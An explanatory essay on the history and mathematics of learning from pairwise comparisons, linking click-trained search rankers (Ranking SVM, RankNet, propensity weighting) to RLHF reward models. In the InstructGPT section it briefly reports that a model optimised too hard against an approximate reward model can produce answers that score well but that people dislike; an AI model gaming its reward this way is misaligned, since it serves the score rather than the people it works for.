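# Dueling bandits, search-engine clicks and the origins of reinforcement learning from human feedback

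## How comparisons train search engines and language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Usually, a person picks the better of two answers to the same request, a separate network learns to predict such picks, and the system is then trained to produce answers that the network scores highly. OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that the method works with modern neural networks, and they and Anthropic later applied it to language models. Search engines learned from comparisons earlier. In 2002 the Cornell computer scientist Thorsten Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, trained one on its users' clicks, which he treated as signs that a user preferred one result to another. From 2009 he and his colleagues developed a theory of learning from comparisons, called dueling bandits.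 The two lines of work share a good deal of mathematics, some of it much older than either.

### Why ask for comparisons

A person can say which of two web pages, or two chatbot answers, is better without using a scale. To grade them from one to five, she must decide what a four means, apply that meaning consistently for hours and agree on it with her colleagues.

*Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008) tested whether choosing between two pages is easier than grading them one at a time. Six Microsoft employees experienced in judging pages assessed results for 51 queries from Microsoft's search logs. For some queries they graded each page on five levels from Bad to Perfect, and for others they saw two pages side by side and chose one. The median time was 2.87 seconds for a choice and 6.33 seconds for a grade. Choices were faster partly because the preferred page stayed on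 the screen for the next choice, so the assessors remembered it, but even when a page appeared for the first time, a choice took only 3.89 seconds.

The result on agreement is less secure. When one assessor preferred a page, a second assessor who saw the same pair did so about three times in four. To get a comparable figure from the grades, Carterette and colleagues read a higher grade as a preference and treated equal grades as a coin toss, which gave agreement of about two in three. If assessors would really agree on more than about 80% of those ties, agreement would be higher for grades than for comparisons. Clarke and Vtyurina (2020) nonetheless treat it as settled that comparisons are faster and more consistent, and add that they match users' clicks better than grades do. Comparing every pair requires many judgments, because 15 pages make 105 pairs. But when the Microsoft assessors preferred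 A to B and B to C, they preferred A to C more than 99% of the time, so a sorting procedure could have skipped most of the pairs.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind also came to prefer comparisons to scores. Their 2017 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, reports that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially when judging the movements of simulated robots. On the robot tasks, a network that learned from comparisons also did much better than one that learned from the true scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in size. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

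Joachims, by contrast, used comparisons because his data contained no stronger information. Users seldom rate search results, so he had to rely on their clicks. A click indicates only which link seemed most promising among those the user looked at, and all of those may be poor.

### The three steps of RLHF, and search beside them

In RLHF, developers collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them and optimise the system against that model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Before these steps, OpenAI had contractors write good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

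Contractors from a team of about 40 ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model is a language model altered to take a prompt and an answer and output a single number. Training adjusts the model so that the answers people preferred tend to get higher numbers. It uses the pairwise logistic loss, a formula that Microsoft's search ranker RankNet had used earlier.

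In the optimisation step InstructGPT writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) changes InstructGPT so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person judges anything at this stage. The algorithm maximises, in essence, the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π₀ is the probability that its starting version gave. The subtracted term penalises the model for drifting away from the starting version, and β sets the size of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgements, and a system optimised too hard against it can produce answers that score well but that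 people dislike. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Using a reward model saves human time, because reinforcement learning needs feedback on far more attempts than people could judge. Christiano and colleagues asked people about less than 1% of their agents' interactions, and the reward model supplied feedback on the rest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to preference-based reinforcement learning, an academic field that began in 2011. The name RLHF appeared roughly a decade later.

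Joachims recorded each search query together with the ranked list the engine showed and the links the user clicked. A user who skips the second link and clicks the third has probably found the third more promising. From many such preferences, his program learned a function that scores pages, so that sorting them by score gives a good order. Users also click less on links further down the list, regardless of what those links contain, so Joachims, Granka and colleagues call clicks informative but biased in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007).

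In both procedures, people choose and a scoring function learns from their choices. A search engine uses the scores to sort existing pages, but a language model has to write its answers, so it needs the optimisation step, which Joachims's 2002 system did not have. OpenAI's paid contractors followed written instructions and gave explicit feedback, while the searchers gave implicit feedback as they looked for information.

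### The Bradley–Terry model

Even trained judges disagree. OpenAI's labellers concurred on 72.6% of comparisons. A method that turns choices into scores therefore has to treat each choice as partly a matter of chance. The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a positive number w, its strength, and sets

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where the score s is the logarithm of the strength. Machine learning mostly uses the right-hand form, the logistic function of the difference between two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as the gap grows.

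*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) works through a taste test of four versions of one product. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 trials. Fitted to all the results at once, the model gives version 2 a strength of 0.5193 and version 1 a strength of 0.1082. The chance that version 2 wins is then 0.5193 / (0.5193 + 0.1082), or about 0.83, which predicts 116 wins in 140 trials. The prediction differs from the observed 112 because the model uses the same strength for a version in all its comparisons. This also lets the model predict the results of comparisons that were never made. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4 with each other, but their strengths of 0.2294 and 0.1431, which come from their results against versions 1 and 2, imply that version 3 would win about 62% of the time. A reward model computes the score from the text, so it can score even an answer that no labeller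 has compared with anything.

Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary and researchers have to choose one. Bradley makes the strengths add up to one. Ouyang and colleagues shift the reward model's scores so that the answers written by the contractors themselves have an average score of zero.

The idea behind the model is older than either field. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He reasoned that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, and he defined his scale so that these impressions form a normal, bell-shaped distribution around a typical value. The share of judgments that favour one specimen over another then determines the distance between them on the scale.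 In the simplest of Thurstone's five cases, if judges prefer one specimen to another 84% of the time, the distance is about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the impressions made by a single specimen.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Bradley's interest came from taste testing, where the senses tire and people judge better with few samples. The model replaces Thurstone's normal curve with the logistic one, and Bradley reports that the two give very similar results in practice. In an early example, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three different diets. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. The judges differed sharply, but their pooled results make the diets look nearly alike.

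InstructGPT's reward model pools its contractors' judgments in much the same way. Nathan Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, objects that a single number has to stand for helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, as well as the judges' culture and taste. He also observes that almost everyone still trains on pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry formula.

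Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with devising the Bradley-Terry model before Bradley and Terry did, for chess tournaments in the late 1920s.

### Bandits and regret

A search engine that learns while people are using it also faces a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A learner has several arms, each with an unknown average payout, and in every round it pulls one and sees what that arm pays. It can exploit what it knows by pulling the arm that has done best so far, or explore by trying another that may be better. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives a well-known compromise, the upper confidence bound rule. The learner adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / N) to each arm's observed average payout, where t counts all rounds and N counts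 the pulls of that arm, and it picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger for arms the learner has seldom tried, which makes it more likely to try them again.

Regret is the total reward lost by not choosing the best arm from the start. If one arm pays 60 cents on average and another pays 50, each pull of the poorer arm adds 10 cents of regret, and a learner that alternates between them has 50 dollars of regret after 1,000 rounds. A learner that tries each arm 50 times and then stays with the one that paid more has only 5 dollars of regret if it picks the better arm. After so short a trial it may pick the wrong one, and then its regret keeps growing. Theorists therefore look for algorithms with sublinear regret, which means that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

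Each ranked list that a search engine shows resembles the pull of a bandit's arm, and a bad list wastes a real person's time. Since a click does not give a numerical reward, Joachims and his colleagues compared two arms instead, which is the dueling bandits problem. Ouyang and colleagues also call their optimisation step a bandit environment, because each round consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward. But their reward is a number again, and they do not track regret. OpenAI cared about how the finished model performed, so the two uses of "bandit" have less in common than they might appear to.

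### Four relations between an earlier work and a later one

A shared formula or term is not enough to establish how two groups came to use it. The later group may have adopted the earlier method or cited the earlier work only as background. Both may have drawn on an older source, or the later group may have found the idea independently. The answer can differ between parts of the same paper.

The best evidence that one work borrowed from another is a statement in the later work that names what its authors borrowed. Ouyang and colleagues write that their methodology follows two earlier papers, on continuing text in a given style and on summarising. Christiano and colleagues write that their way of eliciting preferences "closely follows" a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, and they list the differences. Without such a statement, reused code, an arbitrary constant that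 appears in both works or a shared author is weaker evidence of borrowing.

Christiano and colleagues cite some papers only as background. In half a sentence, they mention several that used human preferences outside reinforcement learning, including one on computer animation and one on breeding pictures. A citation can fairly be called background if every equation and procedure in the later work would still have a source without it.

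To show that two works drew on a common source, we would want both to cite it and to share nothing beyond what it contains. For search and RLHF, the obvious candidate is the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues name it, along with a choice rule from psychology and the Elo ratings of chess players. If the two fields also share something that none of these contains, a common source will not explain it.

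Rediscovery is the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires showing that the later authors did not know the earlier work. Their own testimony helps, as does evidence that they started from a different problem and different predecessors, or published at nearly the same time. Hamilton and colleagues accept that Bradley and Terry, who were comparing foods, found Zermelo's chess model independently, and Bradley says the same of L. R. Ford, who proposed it again in 1957. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise describe preference-based reinforcement learning as the independent work of two groups in 2011. Sometimes the evidence supports only a guess. In 1988 Harry Joe derived the Bradley–Terry model from a principle of maximum entropy, as Henery had done in 1986, and Hamilton and colleagues write that Joe "seems to have been unaware" of Henery's work. Similarity alone is even weaker evidence.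 Hamilton and colleagues also credit a 1969 paper by Daniels with linking the model to what is now recognisable as a version of PageRank, Google's early method of ranking pages, but we cannot tell from this whether Google's founders had read Daniels.

Authors may know of earlier work and still not cite it, because they are short of space, cite a recent paper that cites the older one, or regard the result as common knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues write that the difference between two rewards in their reward model represents the log odds of a labeller's preference. This is the Bradley–Terry model, but they don't name Bradley or Terry there and cite only a 2020 paper on summarising. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, had cited both men by name in 2017.

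## Cornell's search engine trained on clicks

In 1996 Joachims and two co-authors published data from LASER, a search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon University's computer science school. LASER could rank pages in three ways, and people who judged the results found large differences in quality. The positions of the clicks hardly differed, though the better rankings should have drawn clicks closer to the top if a click meant that a page was good. Over about 1,400 queries, the average position of the clicked links was 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04 for the three rankings, and the margins of error were several times larger than the differences.

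Joachims used these figures again in 2002 to explain why a click is not an absolute sign of relevance. Users choose among roughly the first ten links, so a poor list gets clicks in much the same places as a good one. A page that suits the user far better may be at position 200, where nobody sees it.

### From clicks to pairs

Joachims's example is a search for "support vector machine", the name of a machine learning method. The user saw ten links and clicked on those at positions 1, 3 and 7. If he read the list from the top, he saw link 2 before he clicked on link 3 and decided against it. On his way down to link 7 he also passed over links 4, 5 and 6. Joachims's rule is that a user prefers a clicked link to every unclicked link above it. Here it yields five pairwise preferences, where a ≻ b means that the user prefers link a to link b:

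$$3 \succ 2, \quad 7 \succ 2, \quad 7 \succ 4, \quad 7 \succ 5, \quad 7 \succ 6$$

The click on link 1 yields no pair because no link ranks above it. The rule does not compare the three clicked links with one another, and it leaves out links 8 to 10 because the user may never have looked at them. It also assumes that a page's title and address tell the user enough to choose by. Joachims claims only that each preference is right more often than chance.

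In a longer 2007 paper, Joachims and colleagues trace this way of reading clicks to the economic theory of revealed preference. Economists cannot observe how much a consumer values a product, but they can infer something about that value from what she buys when other products are available. A searcher who clicks on a result is likewise choosing from a limited set.

### The Ranking SVM

To learn from such pairs, Joachims needed a measure of how far a ranking departs from the one the user would want. He chose Kendall's tau, a standard statistic for the agreement between two orderings. Let P be the number of pairs of documents that both rankings put in the same order, and Q the number that they put in opposite orders. Then

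$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q} = 1 - \frac{2Q}{P + Q}$$

Suppose one ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other is 3, 2, 1, 4, 5. They disagree on three of the ten pairs, so tau is (7 − 3) / 10, or 0.4. Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and opposite rankings a tau of −1. Since the total number of pairs is fixed, maximizing tau means minimizing Q, the number of misordered pairs. This suits click data because clicks reveal some pairs from the user's ideal ranking, though not the full ranking, and a program can count how many of those pairs another ranking gets wrong.

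Joachims built a program for this purpose called the Ranking SVM (SVM stands for support vector machine). It describes the match between a query q and a document d with a list of numbers Φ(q, d), called features, such as how many words the two share. It multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results to get the score w · Φ(q, d), and sorts the documents by that score.

Ideally, the program would find the weights that put the most pairs in the right order. That problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method of solving it exactly is known, so Joachims solved an easier one. For every pair in which the user preferred document a to document b, the Ranking SVM asks a to score at least one point more than b, and it allows a shortfall ξ, called a slack variable, at a price:

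$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot w + C \sum \xi_{ab}$$

$$\text{subject to } w \cdot \Phi(q,a) \ge w \cdot \Phi(q,b) + 1 - \xi_{ab}, \quad \xi_{ab} \ge 0$$

If a leads b by 1.5 points, the slack is zero. If a leads by 0.3, the slack is 0.7, and if a trails by 0.3, the slack is 1.3. Every misordered pair has a slack of at least 1, so the sum of the slacks is at least the number of misordered pairs, and reducing the sum tends to reduce Q. The term ½ w · w keeps the weights small. Without it, multiplying all the weights by a large number could turn any tiny lead into a full point. The constant C sets how heavily the slacks count relative to the size of the weights.

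Like the pairwise logistic loss, the Ranking SVM's constraint depends only on the difference between two scores, but the Ranking SVM does not assign a probability to a user's choice.

Joachims acknowledged earlier work on learning from pairs and named a support vector method by Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer as the closest to his algorithm. Their method places all items on a single scale, whereas a search engine's scores need to be consistent only within one query. Cohen, Schapire and Singer had already discussed learning from clicks, but they derived the data for their experiments from explicit judgments. Joachims's main addition was a way to get the pairs from people's ordinary searches.

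### The Striver experiments

Joachims tested the method on a meta-search engine called Striver, which had no web index of its own. It passed each query to Google, MSNSearch, Excite, Altavista and Hotbot, pooled their top 100 links, ranked the pool with its own scoring function and displayed the first 50. Every link led through a server that logged the click before sending the user to the page.

Thirty-eight of the features recorded where the five engines had placed a page, for example whether it was in Google's top ten. Three measured how well the query matched the page's title and address. About 20,000 more recorded details such as the length of the address, its country code and domain. Joachims chose features that were easy to program and did not tune them.

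Joachims ran an offline test on his own searches from October 2001, which gave 112 queries with at least one click. He extracted preference pairs with his rule and, for each clicked page, added 50 artificial pairs that placed it above pages drawn at random from the pool. He trained the Ranking SVM on some of the queries and tested it on the rest. With 80 training queries, it misordered about 10% of the pairs. Google and MSNSearch did much worse, but the comparison probably favors the Ranking SVM, because Joachims had been looking at a mixture of those two engines' results and his rule records a preference only when the user passes over a link that stood higher in the mixture. He took the test to show that the program could predict preferences, and he left open whether it improved searching.

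The live test began on 31 October 2001. About 20 researchers and students in an artificial intelligence group at the University of Dortmund used Striver for their ordinary searches, and by 20 November they had produced 260 queries with clicks. Joachims trained the Ranking SVM on these and ran Striver with the new scoring function until 2 December. In that period Striver mixed its ranking with a rival ranking in a single list, and Joachims counted which ranking's results drew more clicks. One rival, Toprank, listed the pages that any engine had ranked first, then those that any engine had ranked second, and so on.

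| Rival | Queries with more clicks for the Ranking SVM | Queries with more clicks for the rival | Equal clicks | No clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 27 | 19 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Toprank | 21 | 9 | 11 | 11 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The win over Toprank is the most informative because Toprank also drew on several engines, so pooling results cannot explain it, whereas pooling might explain Striver's advantage over Google.

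The learned weights suggest where the improvement came from. A match between the query and the page's title had the largest weight, 0.60, followed by a place in Google's top ten, 0.48. Pages from CiteSeer, a library of computer science papers, gained 0.22, pages with German addresses gained 0.17, and pages that no engine had ranked first lost 0.38. These preferences make sense for computer scientists in Dortmund but would serve most other people poorly, so Joachims saw the result as an argument for fitting search engines to small groups of users.

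### What searchers look at

The rule for extracting pairs depends on a guess about where people look. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tested that guess with an eye tracker in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*. They asked 34 Cornell undergraduates to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, starting from Google, and got usable recordings from 29. For a second study they recruited 22 more students and got usable recordings from 16. Six of the 16 saw Google's normal results, five saw them with the top two swapped, and five saw the whole page of results in reverse order. None of the students noticed the changes.

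On average the students did read from top to bottom. Before clicking on the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and at the first 74% of the time. They had looked at the result just below their click only about half the time. The guess is therefore mostly right, though some of the results that the rule treats as rejected had escaped the user's eye. (The eye tracker also missed some glances. It failed to record a look at the clicked result itself in up to a fifth of cases.)

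The students looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. To find out whether this was because Google's first result was better, Joachims and colleagues had judges rate the results, then looked at the searches where a student clicked on exactly one of the top two. In the swapped order, students chose the better result 15 times out of 16 when it was first, but only 7 times out of 17 when it was second. The normal order produced the same pattern, with 19 out of 20 and 2 out of 7.

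Position bias therefore has at least two sources. People often don't see results further down, and even when they see two results equally well, they tend to choose the upper one. In 2005 Joachims and colleagues concluded that users trust the search engine to put the best page first, and called the effect trust bias. Two years later, Joachims and colleagues reported the influence of position as a finding but offered trust only as a possible cause. This more cautious claim is better supported, since nobody had asked the students why they clicked.

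Students who saw the reversed lists looked further down and clicked on lower links, but the results they chose were still less relevant on average than those other students chose from the normal lists. A click is therefore weaker evidence of relevance on a bad page of results than on a good one, which fits what LASER's users had done.

Joachims and colleagues then compared five rules for turning clicks into pairs. Judges who had not taken part in the searches ordered the results by relevance, with ties allowed. In the first study they saw only the descriptions that Google displays, and in the second they judged both the descriptions and the pages. The table gives the share of pairs, excluding ties, on which each rule agreed with the judge.

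| Pairs the rule produces | First study, descriptions | Second study, descriptions | Second study, pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked result over all unclicked results above it | 80.8% | 83.1% | 78.2% |
| Last clicked result over all unclicked results above it | 83.1% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| Clicked result over results clicked earlier | 67.2% | 46.9% | 64.3% |
| Clicked result over an unclicked result directly above it | 82.3% | 81.6% | 80.7% |
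| Clicked result over an unclicked result directly below it | 84.1% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| *Agreement between two judges* | 89.5% | 82.5% | 86.4% |

Joachims's 2002 rule (top row) came within about nine percentage points of the agreement between judges, and matched it on the descriptions in the second study. Restricting the rule to the last click may help slightly. Preferring later clicks to earlier ones does not work reliably.

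Treating a clicked result as better than the one below it was the rule that scored highest in the first study, but the score is misleading. The rule's pairs always agree with Google's order, which is usually good, so even a user who blindly clicked on the first link every time would have produced pairs that were 62.4% correct. The rule's accuracy fell when the experimenters changed the order. The 2002 rule does not benefit from Google's order, because each of its pairs contradicts the order on the screen, and its accuracy did not change significantly when the lists were swapped or reversed.

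The figures in the table have margins of error of about 4 to 15 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because several pairs often come from the same search and are not independent. The participants were also young and used search engines often. Still, the study supports the claim that clicks, when read as comparisons, are nearly as informative as the judgments of untrained people who take the time to rank the results.

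### Pairs that turn a ranking upside down

Each pair produced by the 2002 rule puts a lower result above a higher one. This is the rule's strength but also its main defect, because a program can satisfy every pair by reversing the list. In the "support vector machine" example, the order from link 10 down to link 1 satisfies all five pairs, since it places link 7 above links 6, 5, 4 and 2, and link 3 above link 2. The artificial pairs that Joachims added in 2002 helped to prevent such a reversal by keeping clicked pages above random ones and the new ranking close to the old.

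In *Query Chains* (2005), Radlinski and Joachims dealt with the problem more directly. They gave the Ranking SVM features recording a page's place in the original ranking and kept the weights on those features above a positive minimum. A page then kept its place unless the clicks provided enough evidence to move it. They also drew pairs from successive searches. Users of Cornell's library site often typed "Lexis Nexus" before correcting it to "Lexis Nexis", and a page they clicked after the correction was presumably what they had wanted the first time. In a live test on that site, users clicked more on the learned ranking in 32% of queries and more on the original in 20%.

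These fixes keep the ranking from reversing, but they do not remove the bias in the data. A good page at position 9 still gets few clicks because few people see it.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, corrected for this with inverse propensity weighting, a statistical method also used in surveys. If young people are half as likely as others to answer a questionnaire, each young person's answer counts twice.

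In their model, a user clicks on a result if she looks at it and finds it relevant. Whether she looks depends only on its position. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the probabilities that a user looks at each position, which statisticians call propensities. A good ranking puts the relevant results near the top, so the aim is to make the sum of their positions small. Joachims and colleagues estimate that sum for a new ranking S from n recorded searches:

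$$\hat{R}(S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \sum_{y \text{ clicked in search } i} \frac{\text{position of } y \text{ in } S}{p_{\text{position where the user saw } y}}$$

Suppose 100 people make the same search. Page A is in first position and suits 30 of them, while page B is in fifth position and suits 60. In their simulations, Joachims and colleagues set the probability that a person looks at position k to 1/k, so everyone sees page A and one person in five sees page B. A gets 30 clicks and B gets 12, and a program that only counts clicks will keep A on top. Dividing each page's clicks by its propensity, the probability that a person looks at it, gives 30 / 1 = 30 for A and 12 / 0.2 = 60 for B, which are the numbers of people each page suits. To compare two orders, the method multiplies each page's weighted clicks by its position and adds the results. Putting A first and B second gives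 30 × 1 + 60 × 2 = 150, and the opposite order gives 60 × 1 + 30 × 2 = 120. The order with the lower total is better, so B moves to the top.

The Ranking SVM needs only a small change to use these weights. Each click places the clicked result above every other candidate, whether or not the user saw it, and the slack variables from that click are weighted by 1/p. This removes the need to infer which results the user rejected. OpenAI's contractors saw every answer in a set when they ranked it, so a reward model's training data doesn't need this correction.

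The propensities come from a brief experiment, which only has to measure them relative to one another. The search engine occasionally swaps its top result with one further down. If people click on a page 40% of the time when it is first and 10% of the time when it is fifth, they are a quarter as likely to look at fifth place as at first, because the page has not changed.

Joachims and colleagues first simulated clicks on search results that Yahoo's judges had already graded, so they knew which results were relevant. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted method approached the performance of a Ranking SVM trained on the true grades, even though about a third of the clicks were on irrelevant results. The unweighted version barely improved with more clicks. It did better than the weighted method when there were few clicks, because weighting can give a single click at a rarely seen position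 a very large influence. Capping the weights reduced this problem.

They also ran a live test on a search engine for scientific articles. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2018), summarizing the work under the same title, identify the engine as arXiv's full-text search. After they had collected clicks for three weeks, the weighted method beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking on 87 queries and lost on 48. It beat the unweighted Ranking SVM on 95 queries and lost on 60.

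The model leaves out trust bias because it assumes that position affects only whether people look. The students in the eye-tracking study had looked at both top results and still favoured the upper one. If trust leads people to click on bad results at the top, dividing by a propensity cannot remove those extra clicks. Joachims and colleagues note that the model could be extended to cover trust. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proposes affine corrections, which add or subtract an amount as well as multiplying.

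A much larger test has since raised doubts about how well these corrections work in practice. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) used data from the Chinese search engine Baidu, which has released records of 1.2 billion search sessions. They found strong position bias. Correcting for it made their models better at predicting clicks but did not consistently improve the rankings as graded by experts. The choice of loss function and features mattered far more. When they trained language models to rank results, inverse propensity weighting made the rankings worse, and the best of their six models had learned from uncorrected clicks.

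The Baidu result does not directly contradict the earlier live test, because the arXiv test compared rankings by users' clicks and the Baidu study by experts' grades. Hager and colleagues suggest that the experts may not have wanted the same pages as the users. The models had also learned only from results in the top ten, whereas the experts graded pages drawn from the top thousand.

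## RankNet and the loss function of reward models

The Ranking SVM stops adjusting a pair of pages once the preferred page scores at least a full point higher. *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) described RankNet, a Microsoft search ranker that converts the difference in scores into a probability instead. OpenAI later trained its reward models with the same loss function, which is the closest mathematical match between search ranking and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

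### A ranker trained on graded pages

Microsoft's researchers and its web search team began working together on rankings in 2004. Chris Burges recalls in *RankNet*, a Microsoft Research retrospective, that the company's previous system took several days and a cluster of computers to train a ranker. RankNet took a couple of hours on one machine and became the first of three generations of rankers the project shipped.

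RankNet uses 569 numbers to describe the match between a query and a page. Many are counts taken from the page's title, text and address and from the links that point to it. RankNet's main version turns these numbers into a single score with a small neural network of ten hidden units, which can learn how the features act in combination as well as separately. The Ranking SVM would take a weighted sum of them instead.

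The data came from 17,004 queries by English-speaking users in the United States, each with up to 1,000 pages. Human experts had graded some of the pages from 1 for a poor match to 5 for an excellent one. Burges and colleagues made pairs by taking two pages with different grades for the same query and ranking the one with the higher grade first. Microsoft had collected the grades to evaluate top results, so some pages with a grade of 1 were still quite relevant. The team therefore added random ungraded pages as examples of low relevance. In all, they trained on 3,464,289 pairs. RankNet learned from explicit feedback, as reward models do, but its pairs came from the grades of individual pages rather than from people comparing two pages.

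Burges and colleagues measured the results with a standard score, NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). A page with grade r at position j contributes (2^r − 1) / log(1 + j), so an excellent page counts 31 times as much as a poor one, and any page counts four times as much in first place as in fifteenth. The score is the sum over the top 15 places divided by the highest possible sum for that query, so it lies between 0 and 1. On 2,834 test queries, RankNet scored 0.488, or 0.477 without hidden units. The best competing method, a network called RankProp that learned from single pages, scored 0.460. The margin of error on each figure is about 0.01, so the improvement is real but modest. All the scores are low partly because only about 1% of the test pages had grades.

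### Deriving the loss

Suppose a judge prefers item a to item b, and a network gives them the scores s_a and s_b. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that judgment is σ(s_a − s_b), where σ is the logistic function. If the judgments are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of such terms. Training should make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum:

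$$L = -\sum \log \sigma(s_a - s_b) = \sum \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)}\right)$$

Each term is the pairwise logistic loss. RankNet's version is slightly more general because it allows target probabilities other than one. For example, two pages with the same grade can have a target of one half, although such ties made little difference in a test on artificial data.

If page a scores 1.5 and page b scores 1.0, the model gives a 62% chance that a wins. When a is the preferred page, the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47. The derivative of the loss is −0.38 with respect to a's score and +0.38 with respect to b's, so training pushes a's score up and b's down equally. The size of each derivative is the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome. In practice the program changes the network's weights, so the scores of other pages move too. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*,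 pictures the derivatives as arrows attached to the pages in a list.

The Ranking SVM's slack is a margin loss equal to 1 minus the lead (the preferred document's score minus the other's), or zero if the lead exceeds 1. The *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* writes both this loss and RankNet's as functions of the lead alone, which makes them easy to compare.

| Lead of the preferred item | Logistic loss | Logistic push | Margin loss | Margin push |
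|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 3 | 1 |

For badly misordered pairs, the logistic and margin losses both grow roughly linearly, so a wrong label does less damage than it would under a squared error. They differ more when judges disagree. If 62% of judges prefer a, the average logistic loss is lowest at a lead of about 0.5, and if 95% do, at a lead of about 2.9. The average margin loss is lowest at a lead of exactly 1 in both cases, so unlike the logistic loss, it reflects only which side had the majority and not how large the majority was.

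Whether a reward model needs to measure how much better one answer is than another depends on its use. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that it only has to put answers in the right order, and they propose an ordinary classifier as an alternative. The order is enough to pick the best of several finished answers. But InstructGPT's training subtracted a penalty from the reward, so the size of the difference in reward matters when it is traded off against the penalty.

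### Pages, clips and summaries

For one judgment in favour of a, RankNet's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(f(x_a) - f(x_b)\right)$$

where x stands for the 569 numbers that describe a page and f is the network. Christiano and colleagues asked people in 2017 to compare video clips one or two seconds long. Their loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\sum_t \hat r(o_t^a, u_t^a) - \sum_t \hat r(o_t^b, u_t^b)\right)$$

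Here o is what the agent observed at moment t, u is what it did, and the network r̂ predicts a reward for that moment. Christiano and colleagues print the probability in the other Bradley–Terry form, e^A / (e^A + e^B), where A and B are the clips' total rewards. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared summaries of posts from the website Reddit, with the loss

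$$-\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_a) - r(x, y_b)\right)$$

where x is the post and y the summary. The form is the same each time, and only the thing scored changes: a page for a query, a moment of behaviour whose rewards add up over a clip, or a whole summary.

When a person called two clips equally good, the 2017 loss gave each a target of one half, as RankNet does with ties. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of any choice therefore never falls below 5%, so a single judgment can add at most −log 0.05, or about 3, to the loss, whereas RankNet's loss has no upper limit.

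### Choosing among four

A person who has read a long prompt can judge more than two answers to it at little extra cost. For this reason Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people four continuations of a text and asked for the best. They trained OpenAI's reward model with the softmax loss, which extends the logistic one to several options:

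$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

The sum runs over all four continuations, and y_b is the one the person chose. The paper prints the formula without its minus sign, which must be a slip, because minimising that version would lower the score of the chosen text. If the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the person picks the first, the model gave that choice a probability of 0.64, and the loss is 0.44. With only two options, the formula reduces to the pairwise logistic loss.

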